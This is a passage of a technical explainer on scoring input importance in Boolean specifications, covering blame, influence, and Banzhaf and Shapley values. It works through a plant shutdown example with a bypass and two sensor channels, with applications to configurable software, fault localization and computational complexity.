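| Bypass off, channels agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass off, channels disagree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bypass on, channels agree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bypass on, channels disagree | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **5/8** | **17/24** | **3/4** | **3/4** |

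### Why blame breaks the tie

Influence and modified blame give all three inputs the same score, but blame gives the channels a higher score than the bypass. The difference comes from the assignments where an input isn't critical by itself. When the bypass is off and the channels disagree, the specification is already violated. Turning the bypass on can cause a violation but never remove one, so the bypass has no critical set and scores 0. Changing a channel's reading can create or remove a disagreement, so a channel always has some critical set. When the bypass is on and the channels agree, each channel still scores 1/3.

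That 1/3 is the doubtful score from the run (1,0,0). The updated definition of a cause reduces it to 0, so the channels' blame falls to 5/8 and the tie returns. A designer who decided to improve the sensors before the bypass because 17/24 exceeds 5/8 would be relying entirely on the choice of definition.

Modified blame removes the asymmetry by giving the bypass 1/2 when it is off and the channels disagree. It depends only on where flipping an input changes the outcome, not on the direction of the change. If an input is critical in one function wherever it is critical in another, its modified blame is at least as high in the first function as in the second, which ordinary blame doesn't guarantee.

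This makes modified blame less suitable for explaining an actual failure. If the bypass was off and the channels disagreed, the bypass played no part in the violation, but it still scores 1/2, which would mislead someone investigating that run. The score is useful for deciding which components deserve attention in a design.

### What happens when a designer adds an unrelated input

Ordinary blame has a second weakness. In the earlier example with inputs a to d, adding the unrelated input e reversed the order of a and d. The other two scores keep the order:

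| Score | a without e | d without e | a with e | d with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.6302 | 0.7188 | 0.4802 | 0.4688 |
| Influence | 0.3750 | 0.6250 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| Modified blame | 0.6667 | 0.8125 | 0.5260 | 0.6250 |

Adding e does not change the ranking of the older inputs by influence, because e affects them all in the same way. When e is 1, the specification is violated whatever their values, so none of them is critical. When e is 0, each is critical in the same situations as before. Each case covers half of the assignments, so the influence of every older input is halved.

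Harder and colleagues prove more generally that if a group of inputs affects the system only through one combined signal, each input's influence on the system is its influence on the signal multiplied by the signal's influence on the system. The second factor is the same for every input in the group, so it can't change their order. The rule also holds for modified blame with 1/2ᵏ, where adding e multiplies each older input's score by 3/4. Their theorem doesn't cover modified blame with 1/(k+1), although the order stays the same in this example.

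They regard a stable ranking as useful but optional, since embedding a function in a larger system can change how much an input really matters. Stability does seem important while a model is still growing, because a designer who has ranked the sensors shouldn't have to rank them again whenever someone adds an unrelated pump.

Influence is also the only score that satisfies three simple conditions:

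- An input scores 1 if the outcome always equals that input or always equals its opposite.
- An input scores 0 if the outcome never depends on it.
- For any other input z, an input's score is the average of its scores with z fixed at 0 and with z fixed at 1.

We can see why by fixing the other inputs one at a time, averaging at each step, until only functions of a single input remain. Each of these functions scores 1 if it depends on that input and 0 if it is constant. The average of these scores is the influence.

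Blame fails the third condition. Channel A scores 0 with the bypass fixed on, because it can't affect the outcome, and 1 with the bypass fixed off, because it is always critical. The average of these scores is 1/2, but channel A's blame is 17/24, because blame also counts the effect channel A could have if someone first changed the bypass.

### When equal probabilities mislead

The equal weights in the third condition treat 0 and 1 as interchangeable, which is wrong for a bypass that staff rarely use. Equal probabilities also imply that two sensors measuring the same pressure disagree half of the time, which would be unacceptable in any plant.

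Suppose instead that the bypass is on in 10% of situations and the channels disagree in 1%, independently of the bypass. The violation then occurs in 10.9% of situations, nearly always because of the bypass. Blame with the usual share function becomes:

| Average over | Bypass | Each channel |
|---|---|---|
| All assignments, equally likely | 0.625 | 0.708 |
| Failing assignments, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.611 |
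| All situations, realistic probabilities | 0.991 | 0.934 |
| Failing situations, realistic probabilities | 0.913 | 0.390 |

The bypass ranks above the channels when realistic probabilities are used, whereas the channels rank first under equal probabilities. With realistic probabilities, the bypass's average score over failures is more than twice that of a channel. The averages over all situations are close together because 89.1% of situations satisfy the specification, and every input is critical in those situations. A designer who wants to know what typically goes wrong should therefore average over failures only.

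Influence also depends on how probable each input value is. Suppose each input is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The bypass's influence is then the probability that the channels agree, p² + (1 − p)², and each channel's influence is the probability that the bypass is off, 1 − p. The bypass's influence is 0.82 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, while each channel's falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The influences are equal only at p = 1/2 and in the extreme case p = 0.

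A designer who doesn't know p could average the influence over all values of p from 0 to 1. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) restates a result by Owen that this average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages what a player adds to coalitions. The influence at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, which averages the same contributions in a different way. Both identities hold for functions where switching an input on never undoes the outcome, which excludes the plant. They also assume that all inputs are independent and share the same p, so they don't help with sensors that normally agree.

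### Blame in configurable software

The largest application of blame as an average is to software with many optional features. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as an input and each permitted combination of features as a valid configuration. It examines the configurations that show an effect such as a crash or a run time above a threshold.

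Their *feature cause* is a minimal set of feature settings that guarantees the effect in every valid configuration containing it. A feature scores above 0 in a configuration only if it belongs to a feature cause present there. Its score is then 1/m, where m is the smallest number of features, including itself, that must change to reach a valid configuration without the effect. In the plant, "bypass on" is one cause, and each of the two ways for the channels to disagree is another. The channels therefore score 0 when they agree and the bypass is on, as under the updated definition. Each of the three inputs has a degree of blame of 1/2, which is its average score over the six failing assignments.

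Their introductory example is an email program with optional signing and encryption. Encryption uses exactly one of three methods: Caesar, AES or RSA. The effect is that an attacker needs more than three months to decipher a message, which happens in the four configurations with AES or RSA. The encryption feature and the Caesar feature each have a degree of blame of 1/2, Caesar because leaving it out is part of a cause. Signing has 0. AES scores 1/2 in the two configurations that use it and 0 in the other two, which gives an average of 1/4, and the same holds for RSA. (The paper prints 3/8 for both, which doesn't follow from its definition.)

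No feature in this example can score 1, because the program's rules never allow an encryption setting to change alone. Replacing AES with Caesar already counts as two changes. Scores from programs with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

A more practical test used a model of an aircraft's velocity controller. Engineers can protect each of its 21 components by installing three copies and taking a majority vote, so there are 2,097,152 configurations. The effect was a failure probability below some threshold, which is desirable, so high blame meant that a component deserved protection. The researchers multiplied the real failure rates by 100 to speed up the analysis. With a threshold of 0.029, the acceleration component scored 1.00, the integrator scored 0.91, and no other component scored above 0.33. With a looser threshold of 0.064, acceleration still came first at 0.61, but two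 summing components followed with 0.41 and 0.35, and the integrator fell to 0.27. Because the ranking depends on the threshold, an engineer has to settle the reliability target before deciding what to protect.

Scoring pairs of features in a third system, the compression tool Lrzip, revealed an anomaly. Higher compression levels should take longer, but the Lrzip algorithm's combinations with levels 7 and 8 had blame for run times above 900 seconds, while its combination with level 9 had none. The measured run times were consistent with this, averaging 1,065 seconds at level 7, 1,182 at level 8 and only 831 at level 9. Comparing those averages directly would have revealed the same anomaly, but the blame scores helped by singling out that comparison among 432 configurations.

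Dubslaff and colleagues discuss several sources for the probabilities, including how often users choose each configuration and how often they report a bug in it. They had no such data, so they gave equal weight to all configurations with the effect. They acknowledge that other weights could change the numbers but think their conclusions would probably hold. They did not test this, and the plant shows that realistic weights can reverse a ranking.

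Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues (2024) later tested another kind of uncertainty in *Feature causality*, since developers often know only for some configurations whether the effect occurs. They introduce *precauses*, which they compute from such incomplete data. For 20 properties of a mine-pump controller with 128 configurations, they revealed the results for a growing random sample and repeated this 500 times. With about 30% of the configurations known, the precauses already described the full set of affected configurations well, with an F-score above 0.8 for every property. (An F-score of 1 would mean that the description covered all the affected configurations and no others.) When they treated Lrzip run times within 5% of each threshold as unknown, only one blame value changed noticeably.

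Computing all the causes can be slow. Liem and Dubslaff (2026) report in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* that earlier implementations handled only small instances. Their algorithm represents all the causes in a compact graph and removes those that apply only to forbidden configurations, without listing the causes one by one.

Debugging tools can avoid choosing probabilities by using the failures developers have observed. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) treats each failing test of a program as a separate situation. Its tool, SoftRex, changes pieces of code and checks whether the test still fails in the same way. A piece of code scores higher if few other pieces have to change with it. It scores at most 1/2 if the change only makes the test fail differently, for example with another error. SoftRex also lowers the score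 if a change is large or breaks tests that used to pass. It then combines the scores across all failing tests.

On Defects4J, a benchmark of real bugs in Java programs, SoftRex ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than the best existing tools of its kind when all of them used the same code changes. This result doesn't show how much the responsibility score contributes, because SoftRex combines it with several other adjustments. Averaging over tests also still involves a choice of weights. If developers have written twenty tests for one module and two for another, a bug in the first can produce many more failing tests, even if users encounter a bug in the second more often.

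## Choosing a biased or an unbiased value

The plant's three inputs score equally on influence, and the channels score slightly higher than the bypass on blame. An operator would probably disagree with both rankings, because turning the bypass on always disables the shutdown, whereas no single reading on channel A is sure to do so. The operator is thinking only about how to cause a violation, but influence and blame also count an input's power to keep the shutdown available. Other scores count only one of these two powers.

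### Five axioms for an importance value

Harder and colleagues use the term *importance value* for any score that satisfies five axioms:

1. Every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. An input that never affects the outcome scores 0.
3. If the outcome always equals one input, or always equals its opposite, that input scores 1.
4. Names and codings don't matter. The scores stay the same if the analyst renames the inputs or swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 for any of them.
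5. If a group of inputs has at least as much control over the outcome in one system as in another, each input in the group scores at least as high in the first system.

The fifth axiom applies when the group affects both systems only through one combined signal, and switching that signal on never undoes a violation. The group then has at least as much control in the first system as in the second if, with the signal on, the first fails wherever the second does and, with the signal off, the first satisfies its specification wherever the second does.

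In the plant, the channels act only through the signal "the channels disagree". This signal has no effect on the shutdown while the bypass is on, but it always determines whether the control logic locks up. Channel A's score under every importance value must therefore be at least as high for the lock-up as for the loss of the shutdown. For example, channel A's influence is 1 for the lock-up and 1/2 for the loss of the shutdown.

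The axioms alone settle some rankings. Suppose a system fails if two particular components break together, or if three others do. Under every importance value, each of the two scores at least as high as each of the three. Similarly, if a violation occurs whenever a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold, as in a weighted vote, an input with a larger weight (ignoring signs) never scores lower than one with a smaller weight. In such systems, switching importance values can create or break a tie but can't reverse a ranking. The plant is not such a system, because no weighted sum can express a disagreement between two channels.

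### What "bias" means here

An importance value is *unbiased* if each input's score is always the same for a function and its negation, and *biased* if the scores can differ. The negation of a violation function is 1 when the system satisfies its specification, so a biased value can give an input different scores for violating the specification and for satisfying it. This is unrelated to prejudice or to statistical bias, where an estimate is too high or too low on average. A biased value can be exact, and it can be the right one to use.

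Harder and colleagues suggest that biased values can be useful for assigning responsibility for a violated specification. But they also prove that blame and influence are unbiased, even though blame is an average of degrees of responsibility.

Negating a function f swaps its 0 and 1 outputs, but the same input flips still change the output. Each input therefore keeps its critical sets, and its degree of responsibility under a given assignment is the same for f and its negation. The scores from a failing run measure responsibility for the violation only because the analyst chose a run that failed.

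Using blame means giving up that choice, because blame also averages over the assignments that satisfy the specification. An analyst who wants to score only violations can leave those assignments out, or can instead measure how much controlling an input helps someone force a violation.

### Cooperative games and two ways to average

Measuring control requires a tool from game theory called a *cooperative game*, which assigns a number to every *coalition*, or set of players. Here the players are inputs, and a coalition is a set of inputs that one person controls. The number is 1 if that person can achieve a stated goal and 0 if not. An input's *contribution* to a coalition is how much the number increases when the person also controls that input.

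An input can contribute to some coalitions and not to others, so its score is its average contribution over all coalitions of the other inputs. The Banzhaf and Shapley values weight these coalitions differently.

- The *Banzhaf value* gives every coalition the same weight. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the others, so each has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.
- The *Shapley value* gives every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n, and divides it equally among the coalitions of that size. A coalition of k inputs has weight 1/(n · C(n − 1, k)), where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1 inputs.

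The Banzhaf value of an input is the probability that adding it makes the goal achievable if the controller has each of the other inputs with probability 1/2. The Shapley value is the probability that the goal becomes achievable when the controller acquires that input, if the controller acquires all the inputs one at a time in a random order. Whenever control of all the inputs is enough to achieve the goal and control of none is not, exactly one input in each order makes the goal achievable, so the Shapley values add up to 1. Banzhaf values can have other totals.

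### Which inputs can force the violation

The *dominating mapping* turns a violation function f into a game in which a coalition succeeds if some setting of its inputs gives a violation (f = 1) for every setting of the other inputs. Applying the same mapping to the negation of f gives a game in which a coalition succeeds if it can guarantee compliance.

| Inputs under control | Can force a violation? | Can guarantee compliance? |
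|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| x | yes | no |
| y | no | no |
| z | no | no |
| x and y | yes | no |
| x and z | yes | no |
| y and z | yes | no |
| x, y and z | yes | yes |

Adding the bypass enables three of the four coalitions of the other inputs to force a violation, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. The exception is the coalition of both channels, which can already force a violation by making the channels disagree. Adding channel A makes a difference only to the coalition of channel B alone, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, and channel B's is the same.

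With three inputs, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair. The bypass's Shapley value is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, and each channel's is 1/6.

Guaranteeing compliance requires control of all three inputs, since the controller has to turn the bypass off and match the two readings. Each input makes a difference only when added to the other two, so all three have a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. By the Banzhaf value, the bypass is three times as important as either reading for forcing a violation, but no more important for guaranteeing compliance.

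Anyone who uses a biased value should therefore check which outcome is coded as 1. Engineers usually write a specification as a formula that is true when the system behaves correctly. If they enter this formula into a tool designed for violation functions, the bypass no longer scores higher than the other inputs. The choice of coding doesn't change influence or blame.

In other systems, the two directions give opposite rankings. Consider a machine with a mode switch m and inputs u, v and w. In mode 1, it violates its specification if u is on or if v differs from w. In mode 0, it violates it if v is on and u differs from w. Someone who controls m and u can force a violation by choosing mode 1 and turning u on. Someone who controls m and v can guarantee compliance by choosing mode 0 and turning v off.

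| Banzhaf value | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| For forcing a violation | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| For guaranteeing compliance | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Every unbiased value gives u and v the same score in this machine, because exchanging u with v and swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for u, v and m turns the violation function into its negation. An unbiased score therefore does not show that u is the better input to lock to prevent sabotage and v is the better one to hold to get a guarantee.

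The dominating mapping assumes that one person sets all the inputs in a coalition and plans for the worst case. This assumption fits an attacker or a careless administrator better than random faults. Suppose ten sensors each report 0 or 1, and a violation occurs whenever an odd number of them report 1. Any single wrong reading changes the outcome, so each sensor has an influence of 1. But an attacker who controls nine sensors and can't see the tenth can't guarantee either outcome, so each sensor has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10. An engineer worried about faulty sensors should use the influence.

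The mapping also does not depend on how probable each input value is. The bypass scores 3/4 whether the staff use it daily or once in ten years.

### Banzhaf or Shapley

Political scientists have long disagreed about which of the two averages measures voting power. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, revives an objection that James Coleman raised against the Shapley value in 1971. The Shapley value was designed for a prize that the winning coalition divides among its members. When a committee passes a law, the consequences for each member are usually fixed, so there is nothing to divide. Coleman preferred to count how often a member's vote is decisive, as the Banzhaf value does.

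The loss from a shutdown is more like the law in Coleman's example than a prize to be divided. The Banzhaf value is therefore the natural choice for a designer who wants to know how often control of an input changes the outcome. The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing something fixed, such as a repair budget, because its scores add up to 1.

Recent work on responsibility nevertheless tends to use the Shapley value. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) applies it to the states of a system model, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to groups of agents. One argument in the 2025 paper is that a degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes, so it ranks a state with a single set of size 3 above a state with hundreds of sets of size 4. The Shapley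 value avoids this. The argument is sound, but it supports the Banzhaf value equally well, because the Banzhaf value also counts every coalition.

### When the controller can see the other inputs

The *rectifying mapping* covers cases where an attacker who has taken over channel A can also read channel B. A coalition achieves its goal if, for every setting of the remaining inputs, its controller can find a setting of its own inputs that produces the violation. The controller sees the remaining inputs before choosing.

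In the plant, any single input is then enough to violate the specification. Whoever controls the bypass can turn it on, and whoever controls channel A can set it to the opposite of channel B. Each input makes a difference only when added to the empty coalition, so all three have a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

These are also the scores for guaranteeing compliance without seeing the other inputs. Harder and colleagues prove that the two always agree. The same proof, with violation and compliance exchanged, shows that the scores for forcing a violation equal those for restoring compliance after seeing the other inputs. It works as follows:

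1. Divide all the inputs between two people. The first sets theirs without seeing the rest and wants a violation. The second then responds and wants compliance. Exactly one of them can be sure of success.
2. Suppose that giving input i to the first person is what enables them to force the violation. Then taking i away from the second person is what stops them from restoring compliance.
3. So i's contribution to a coalition S in the forcing game equals its contribution, in the restoring game, to the coalition of all inputs outside S other than i.
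4. If S has k members, the other coalition has n − 1 − k. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley weights are the same for these two sizes, so the averages are equal.

For the plant, the bypass therefore scores 3/4 and each channel 1/4 for restoring the shutdown with full knowledge of the readings. This is easy to check directly, since an engineer who sees all the readings needs the bypass and either channel.

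If the settings must be chosen in advance, all three inputs are therefore equally important for preventing the failure. If an operator can react to the current readings, the bypass is three times as important as a channel.

An input that is enough to cause a violation by itself scores only 1/4 because a contribution measures what an input adds, and someone who already controls another input gains nothing from a second one. A security analyst who expects an attacker to take over only one input should therefore look only at contributions to the empty coalition. All three inputs then score 1 if the attacker can see the other inputs; otherwise, the bypass scores 1 and each channel scores 0. Harder and colleagues show that this last score satisfies the five axioms even though it ignores all larger coalitions.

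### Averaging over failures only

An analyst who prefers to keep influence or blame can give them a direction by excluding the assignments that satisfy the specification. Harder and colleagues don't consider this option, so the calculations in this part are original. The result for influence, though, closely resembles results in voting theory and reliability engineering.

Let I be the influence of an input, and let Pr[f = 1] be the fraction of assignments that fail.

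1. The assignments in which the input is critical come in pairs that differ only in that input. Since flipping it changes the outcome, one member of each pair fails and the other doesn't.
2. Half of the critical assignments are therefore failing ones. The probability that an assignment fails and the input is critical in it is I/2.
3. Dividing by the probability of a failure gives the average over failing assignments, I/(2 Pr[f = 1]).

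In the plant, I is 1/2 and Pr[f = 1] is 3/4, so each input scores 1/3. For the assignments that satisfy the specification, the same argument gives I/(2 Pr[f = 0]), which is 1 for each input. The two averages differ, so this is a biased value. But every input's influence is divided by the same number, so the ranking is always the same as for influence.

This average satisfies the five axioms too, provided that the analyst sets it to 0 when no assignment fails. The first four are easy to check. For the fifth, suppose a group's combined signal is on with probability q, and the system fails with probability p₁ when the signal is on and p₀ when it is off. An input's influence on the system is its influence on the signal multiplied by p₁ − p₀. Its score is therefore half its influence on the signal, multiplied by

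(p₁ − p₀) / (q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀).

More control means a higher p₁ or a lower p₀, and neither change can lower this fraction.

Coleman's measures of voting power have the same form. A member's *power to prevent action* is the fraction of successful votes that would have failed if the member had withheld support. The *power to initiate action* is the fraction of unsuccessful votes that would have succeeded with the member's support. Leech shows that the first equals the Banzhaf value divided by twice the probability of success, and the second equals the Banzhaf value divided by twice the probability of failure. He also shows that the Banzhaf value is the harmonic mean of the two powers. In the plant, the averages over failing and satisfying assignments are 1/3 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1/2, which equals the influence.

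The two powers can differ greatly. In one of Coleman's examples, any member of a group can raise a fire alarm alone, so each member's power to initiate is 1. With ten members, each member's power to prevent is only 1/1,023, because staying silent would stop the alarm in just one of the 1,023 combinations that set it off. A system that fails when any one of ten components fails has the same structure. Any component can cause a working system to fail, but if all combinations of working and failed components are equally likely, repairing one component almost never ends a failure.

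### Failures with unequal probabilities

The ranking is only certain to stay the same if every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Reliability engineers rarely assume this. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, describes two of their standard measures. *Birnbaum's measure* is the probability that a component is critical. *Criticality importance* is the probability that a component is critical and has failed, given that the system has failed. For independent components whose failure can never help the system, it equals

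Birnbaum's measure × the component's failure probability / the system's failure probability.

If every component fails with probability 1/2, criticality importance is again I/(2 Pr[f = 1]). Otherwise, the multiplier on I differs between components. Suppose two redundant components fail with probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the system fails only if both do. The more reliable component is critical whenever the other has failed, which is 10% of the time, while the less reliable one is critical only 1% of the time. But once the system has failed, repairing either component restores it, so both have a criticality importance of 1.

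In the plant, the same restriction to failures widens the gap between the bypass and the channels. With the earlier realistic probabilities (10% for the bypass, 1% for a disagreement), the bypass is critical in 99% of all situations and each channel in 90%. Among failures, the bypass is critical in 91% and each channel in only 8%. Rausand recommends criticality importance for deciding what to repair first, and by that measure the bypass clearly comes first.

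Rausand's formula assumes that only the failure of a component can harm the system. Channel A doesn't fit, because a change in either direction can create a disagreement. Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, extend the standard measures to such systems by scoring the two directions of change separately and then adding them. With equal probabilities, the parts of Birnbaum's measure for the plant are:

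| Input | Change from 0 to 1 causes a violation | Change from 1 to 0 causes a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Channel A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The totals are the influences. The separate columns are more useful to a designer because they show that a lock on the "on" position would remove all the risk from the bypass, while channel A has no dangerous position to lock.

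### Why blame behaves differently

For the plant, averaging over only the failing assignments gives a blame of 1/2 for the bypass and 11/18 for each channel. Each channel still has more blame than the bypass, but the updated definition of a cause would make them equal, as it would for ordinary blame.

With blame, however, leaving out the satisfying assignments can change a ranking even when all assignments are equally likely. The earlier function with inputs a to d provides an example:

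g = (b AND NOT a AND NOT c) OR (a AND NOT b) OR d.

Suppose a violation also occurs when two new inputs are both on. There are now 64 assignments, of which 49 fail.

| Blame averaged over | a | d |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 assignments | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| The 49 failing assignments | 0.480 | 0.469 |
| The 15 satisfying assignments | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Input d ranks first under ordinary blame because switching it on would always break a system that satisfies its specification. When only failures are considered, a ranks slightly higher than d. The pairing argument for influence doesn't apply to blame, because it uses only assignments in which an input is critical by itself. Blame also includes partial credit for cases where other inputs have to change first, and that credit can differ between the two members of a pair.

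### When the direction makes no difference

A violation function is *monotone* if switching an input from 0 to 1 never undoes a violation. For such functions, Harder and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value of the dominating mapping equals the influence:

1. To force a violation, a controller does best to set every input in the coalition S to 1. The worst case is that all the others are 0. So S can force a violation exactly when f = 1 under that assignment.
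2. Input i therefore contributes to S exactly when it is critical with the inputs in S at 1 and the rest at 0.
3. Each coalition of the other inputs corresponds to one setting of those inputs, and the Banzhaf value gives all of them equal weight. The value is thus the fraction of settings in which i is critical, which is its influence.

To guarantee compliance, a controller sets every input in S to 0, and in the worst case the other inputs are all 1. The rest of the argument is the same. It again gives the influence, and the value is no longer biased.

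Suppose the plant's control logic locked up only when both channels reported 1, instead of when they disagreed. The violation function would be x OR (y AND z), which is monotone, and the influences would be 3/4 for the bypass and 1/4 for each channel. These equal the original plant's Banzhaf values, because the same coalitions can force a violation in both plants.

The result also covers inputs that can only undo a violation, such as a working backup pump, because the fourth axiom lets the analyst swap the meanings of 0 and 1 for these inputs without changing any score. The choice between influence and the Banzhaf value therefore matters only if some input can cause a violation in one situation and prevent it in another, as each channel can. As Beeson and Andrews point out, a fault tree built only from AND and OR gates is monotone, so an engineer needs to consider the choice only if the tree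 contains a NOT gate or something equivalent, such as XOR.

Some scores still differ under monotonicity. In the modified plant, the Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/6, which differ from the influences. Averages over failures also differ from averages over all assignments.

An analyst can also rank the bypass first using an unbiased value. Harder and colleagues discuss a family of unbiased scores, due to Hammer, Kogan and Rothblum, that measure how predictable the outcome becomes when some inputs are known. In the simplest case, an input's score is the squared difference between the probability of a violation when the input is 1 and the probability when it is 0. For the bypass, these probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so it scores 1/4. For a channel, both are 3/4, so it scores 0, because one reading alone gives no information about whether the shutdown is available. This ranking fits the operator's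 view of the bypass, but a score of 0 would be a poor reason to neglect the sensors, since every disagreement between them disables the shutdown.

### Matching the value to the question

The degree of responsibility is still the score to use for one failing run. For questions about the whole system, the table lists the suitable values and their results for the plant. Where a score depends on probabilities, all assignments are treated as equally likely.

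| Question | Value | Bypass | Each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can force the failure, whatever the other inputs are? | Banzhaf value of the dominating mapping for f (Shapley value in brackets) | 0.75 (0.67) | 0.25 (0.17) |
| What can prevent the failure, with settings chosen in advance? | The same for the negation of f | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.25 (0.33) |
| What can prevent the failure, with the other inputs known? | Banzhaf value of the rectifying mapping for the negation of f (Shapley value in brackets) | 0.75 (0.67) | 0.25 (0.17) |
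| Which single change would have averted a typical failure? | Influence, averaged over failing assignments | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| What did a typical failure depend on, alone or with other inputs? | Blame, averaged over failing assignments | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| What matters either way? | Influence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| What matters either way, with credit for joint changes? | Blame | 0.63 | 0.71 |

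## Computing the values exactly or by sampling

The plant has eight assignments, so anyone can work out its scores by hand. A function of 45 inputs has about 35 trillion assignments, and scoring even one can require searching through a huge number of possible critical sets. The values an engineer can compute in practice depend on whether the task is to find one set or to count assignments.

### How hard each value is

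A question belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may be slow. The question "Does channel A have a critical set with at most k members?" is in NP because checking a proposed set takes only two evaluations of f. An *NP oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. With an oracle, an analyst could find the smallest k by binary search, halving the range with each question. This would take about ten questions for 1,000 inputs.

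Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman prove in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (2003) that a logarithmic number of questions to an NP oracle always suffices in binary models. They also prove that computing the degree of responsibility is as hard as any other problem solvable this way, so no algorithm can be fast on every function unless P = NP. In practice, a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for an assignment that makes a formula true, replaces the oracle. Making ten calls to a solver is practical if each one finishes.

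The updated definition of a cause makes the score harder to compute, because its extra check of smaller selections can take exponentially many evaluations for a single critical set. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* proves that computing the score of a single event then requires a stronger oracle, one that answers questions of the form "is there a set such that every selection from it passes?" The proof uses a model whose variables don't affect one another, so the difficulty already arises for plain Boolean functions.

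Chockler and Halpern prove that NP questions asked in parallel are enough to compute blame in binary models. The questions about one situation don't depend on the answers about another, so an analyst can divide the situations among many machines. Their result assumes that the situations are already listed, but a designer's average covers all 2ⁿ assignments, so that list would be exponentially long.

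Computing an input's influence requires counting the assignments in which that input is critical. This problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. Since influence is blame with the but-for share function, a general method for computing design-time blame has to solve this counting problem too.

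### Searching for the smallest critical set

Brute force is enough for high scores. To check whether one of 1,000 inputs scores at least 1/3, a program has to try about 500,000 sets of up to two other inputs. For a score of at least 1/6, it would have to try about 8 trillion sets. Chockler and colleagues think that thresholds such as 1/2 and 1/3 matter most in practice, because engineers usually want a list of the components with low scores rather than each component's exact score.

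For larger sets, a SAT solver can search without listing them. Harder and colleagues give an encoding that an analyst can apply to a single run:

1. For every other input, add a new variable that is 1 if the analyst flips that input.
2. Require that the violation persist after these flips.
3. Require that it disappear when the scored input is flipped too.
4. Require that at most k of the new variables be 1.
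5. Find the smallest k for which the solver finds a solution. The score is 1/(k+1).

In the plant's run (1,1,0), let p mean "flip the bypass" and q mean "flip channel B". Channel A is critical after the flips only if the bypass is off, so p must be 1. The violation then persists only if the channels still disagree, so q must be 0. The solver finds no solution for k = 0 and the set {x} for k = 1, so the score is again 1/2.

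Chockler and colleagues describe a linear-time method, which needs no solver, for *read-once* formulas, in which each input appears only once. The method works upwards from the inputs, recording at each AND or OR gate the fewest flips that change the gate's value and the fewest that make the scored input critical for that gate. The plant's formula isn't read-once, because writing y XOR z with AND, OR and NOT uses each reading twice. Treating each occurrence as a separate input would make the formula read-once but can change the scores. For example, if p, q and r are all 1, then p scores 1 in (p AND q) OR (p AND r), but each copy of p scores only 1/2 if the copies are treated as separate inputs.

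The rules also don't quite match the paper's definition. In the example of the prisoner, who dies if (A AND B) OR C, the original definition gives A's loading of the gun a score of 1/3, but the rules give it 0. When the output is 1, the rules allow only flips that switch something off, which excludes the critical set in which B shoots and C doesn't. For read-once formulas, this restriction yields exactly the score under the updated definition. The original score is just as quick to compute. If the scored input (after any negation) has the same value as the output, k is the sum of the fewest flips needed to set each side branch along the path between them to its neutral value, 0 at an OR gate and 1 at an AND gate. If the values differ, the score is 0.

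### Solvers for structural models

A model with intermediate variables needs a different encoding. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) uses an integer linear program based on the modified definition of a cause. Each variable that isn't part of the outcome can follow its equation, stay at its actual value against its equation and become part of the contingency, or change and become part of the cause. The solver makes as many variables as possible follow their equations. This minimises the combined size of the cause and its contingency, so the solver finds a cause with the highest degree of responsibility.

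On large models, this program answered 63 of 67 queries within two hours each. It took 63 seconds on an artificial model with 8,207 variables. On a 6,600-variable model of how company insiders could steal an encryption key, it took about 23 minutes, and it ran out of memory on a 7,150-variable version of that model. The task is easier if the analyst already suspects certain events. Two other encodings, one of them for a solver that satisfies as many clauses as possible, answered all 224 such queries in under 100 seconds each. An earlier method that listed every solution answered only 187.

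A repair can begin with one highest-scoring cause, but ranking the inputs requires a score for each. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that lists all the causes of an event in any model without loops. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) does this for the outputs of neural networks and also finds the smallest contingency for each cause, whose size directly gives the cause's degree of responsibility. Its search records the smallest contingency found so far and abandons any branch that has already reached that size.

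Database researchers use a related integer linear program for monotone functions. A query's answer may have several independent derivations, each using certain rows of the database. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) looks for the fewest rows to delete so that every derivation that doesn't use a given row fails, but at least one that uses it survives. The given row is then critical, and k is the number of rows deleted.

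When exact search is too slow, *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers a *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. This search can miss causes, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Building blame one flip at a time

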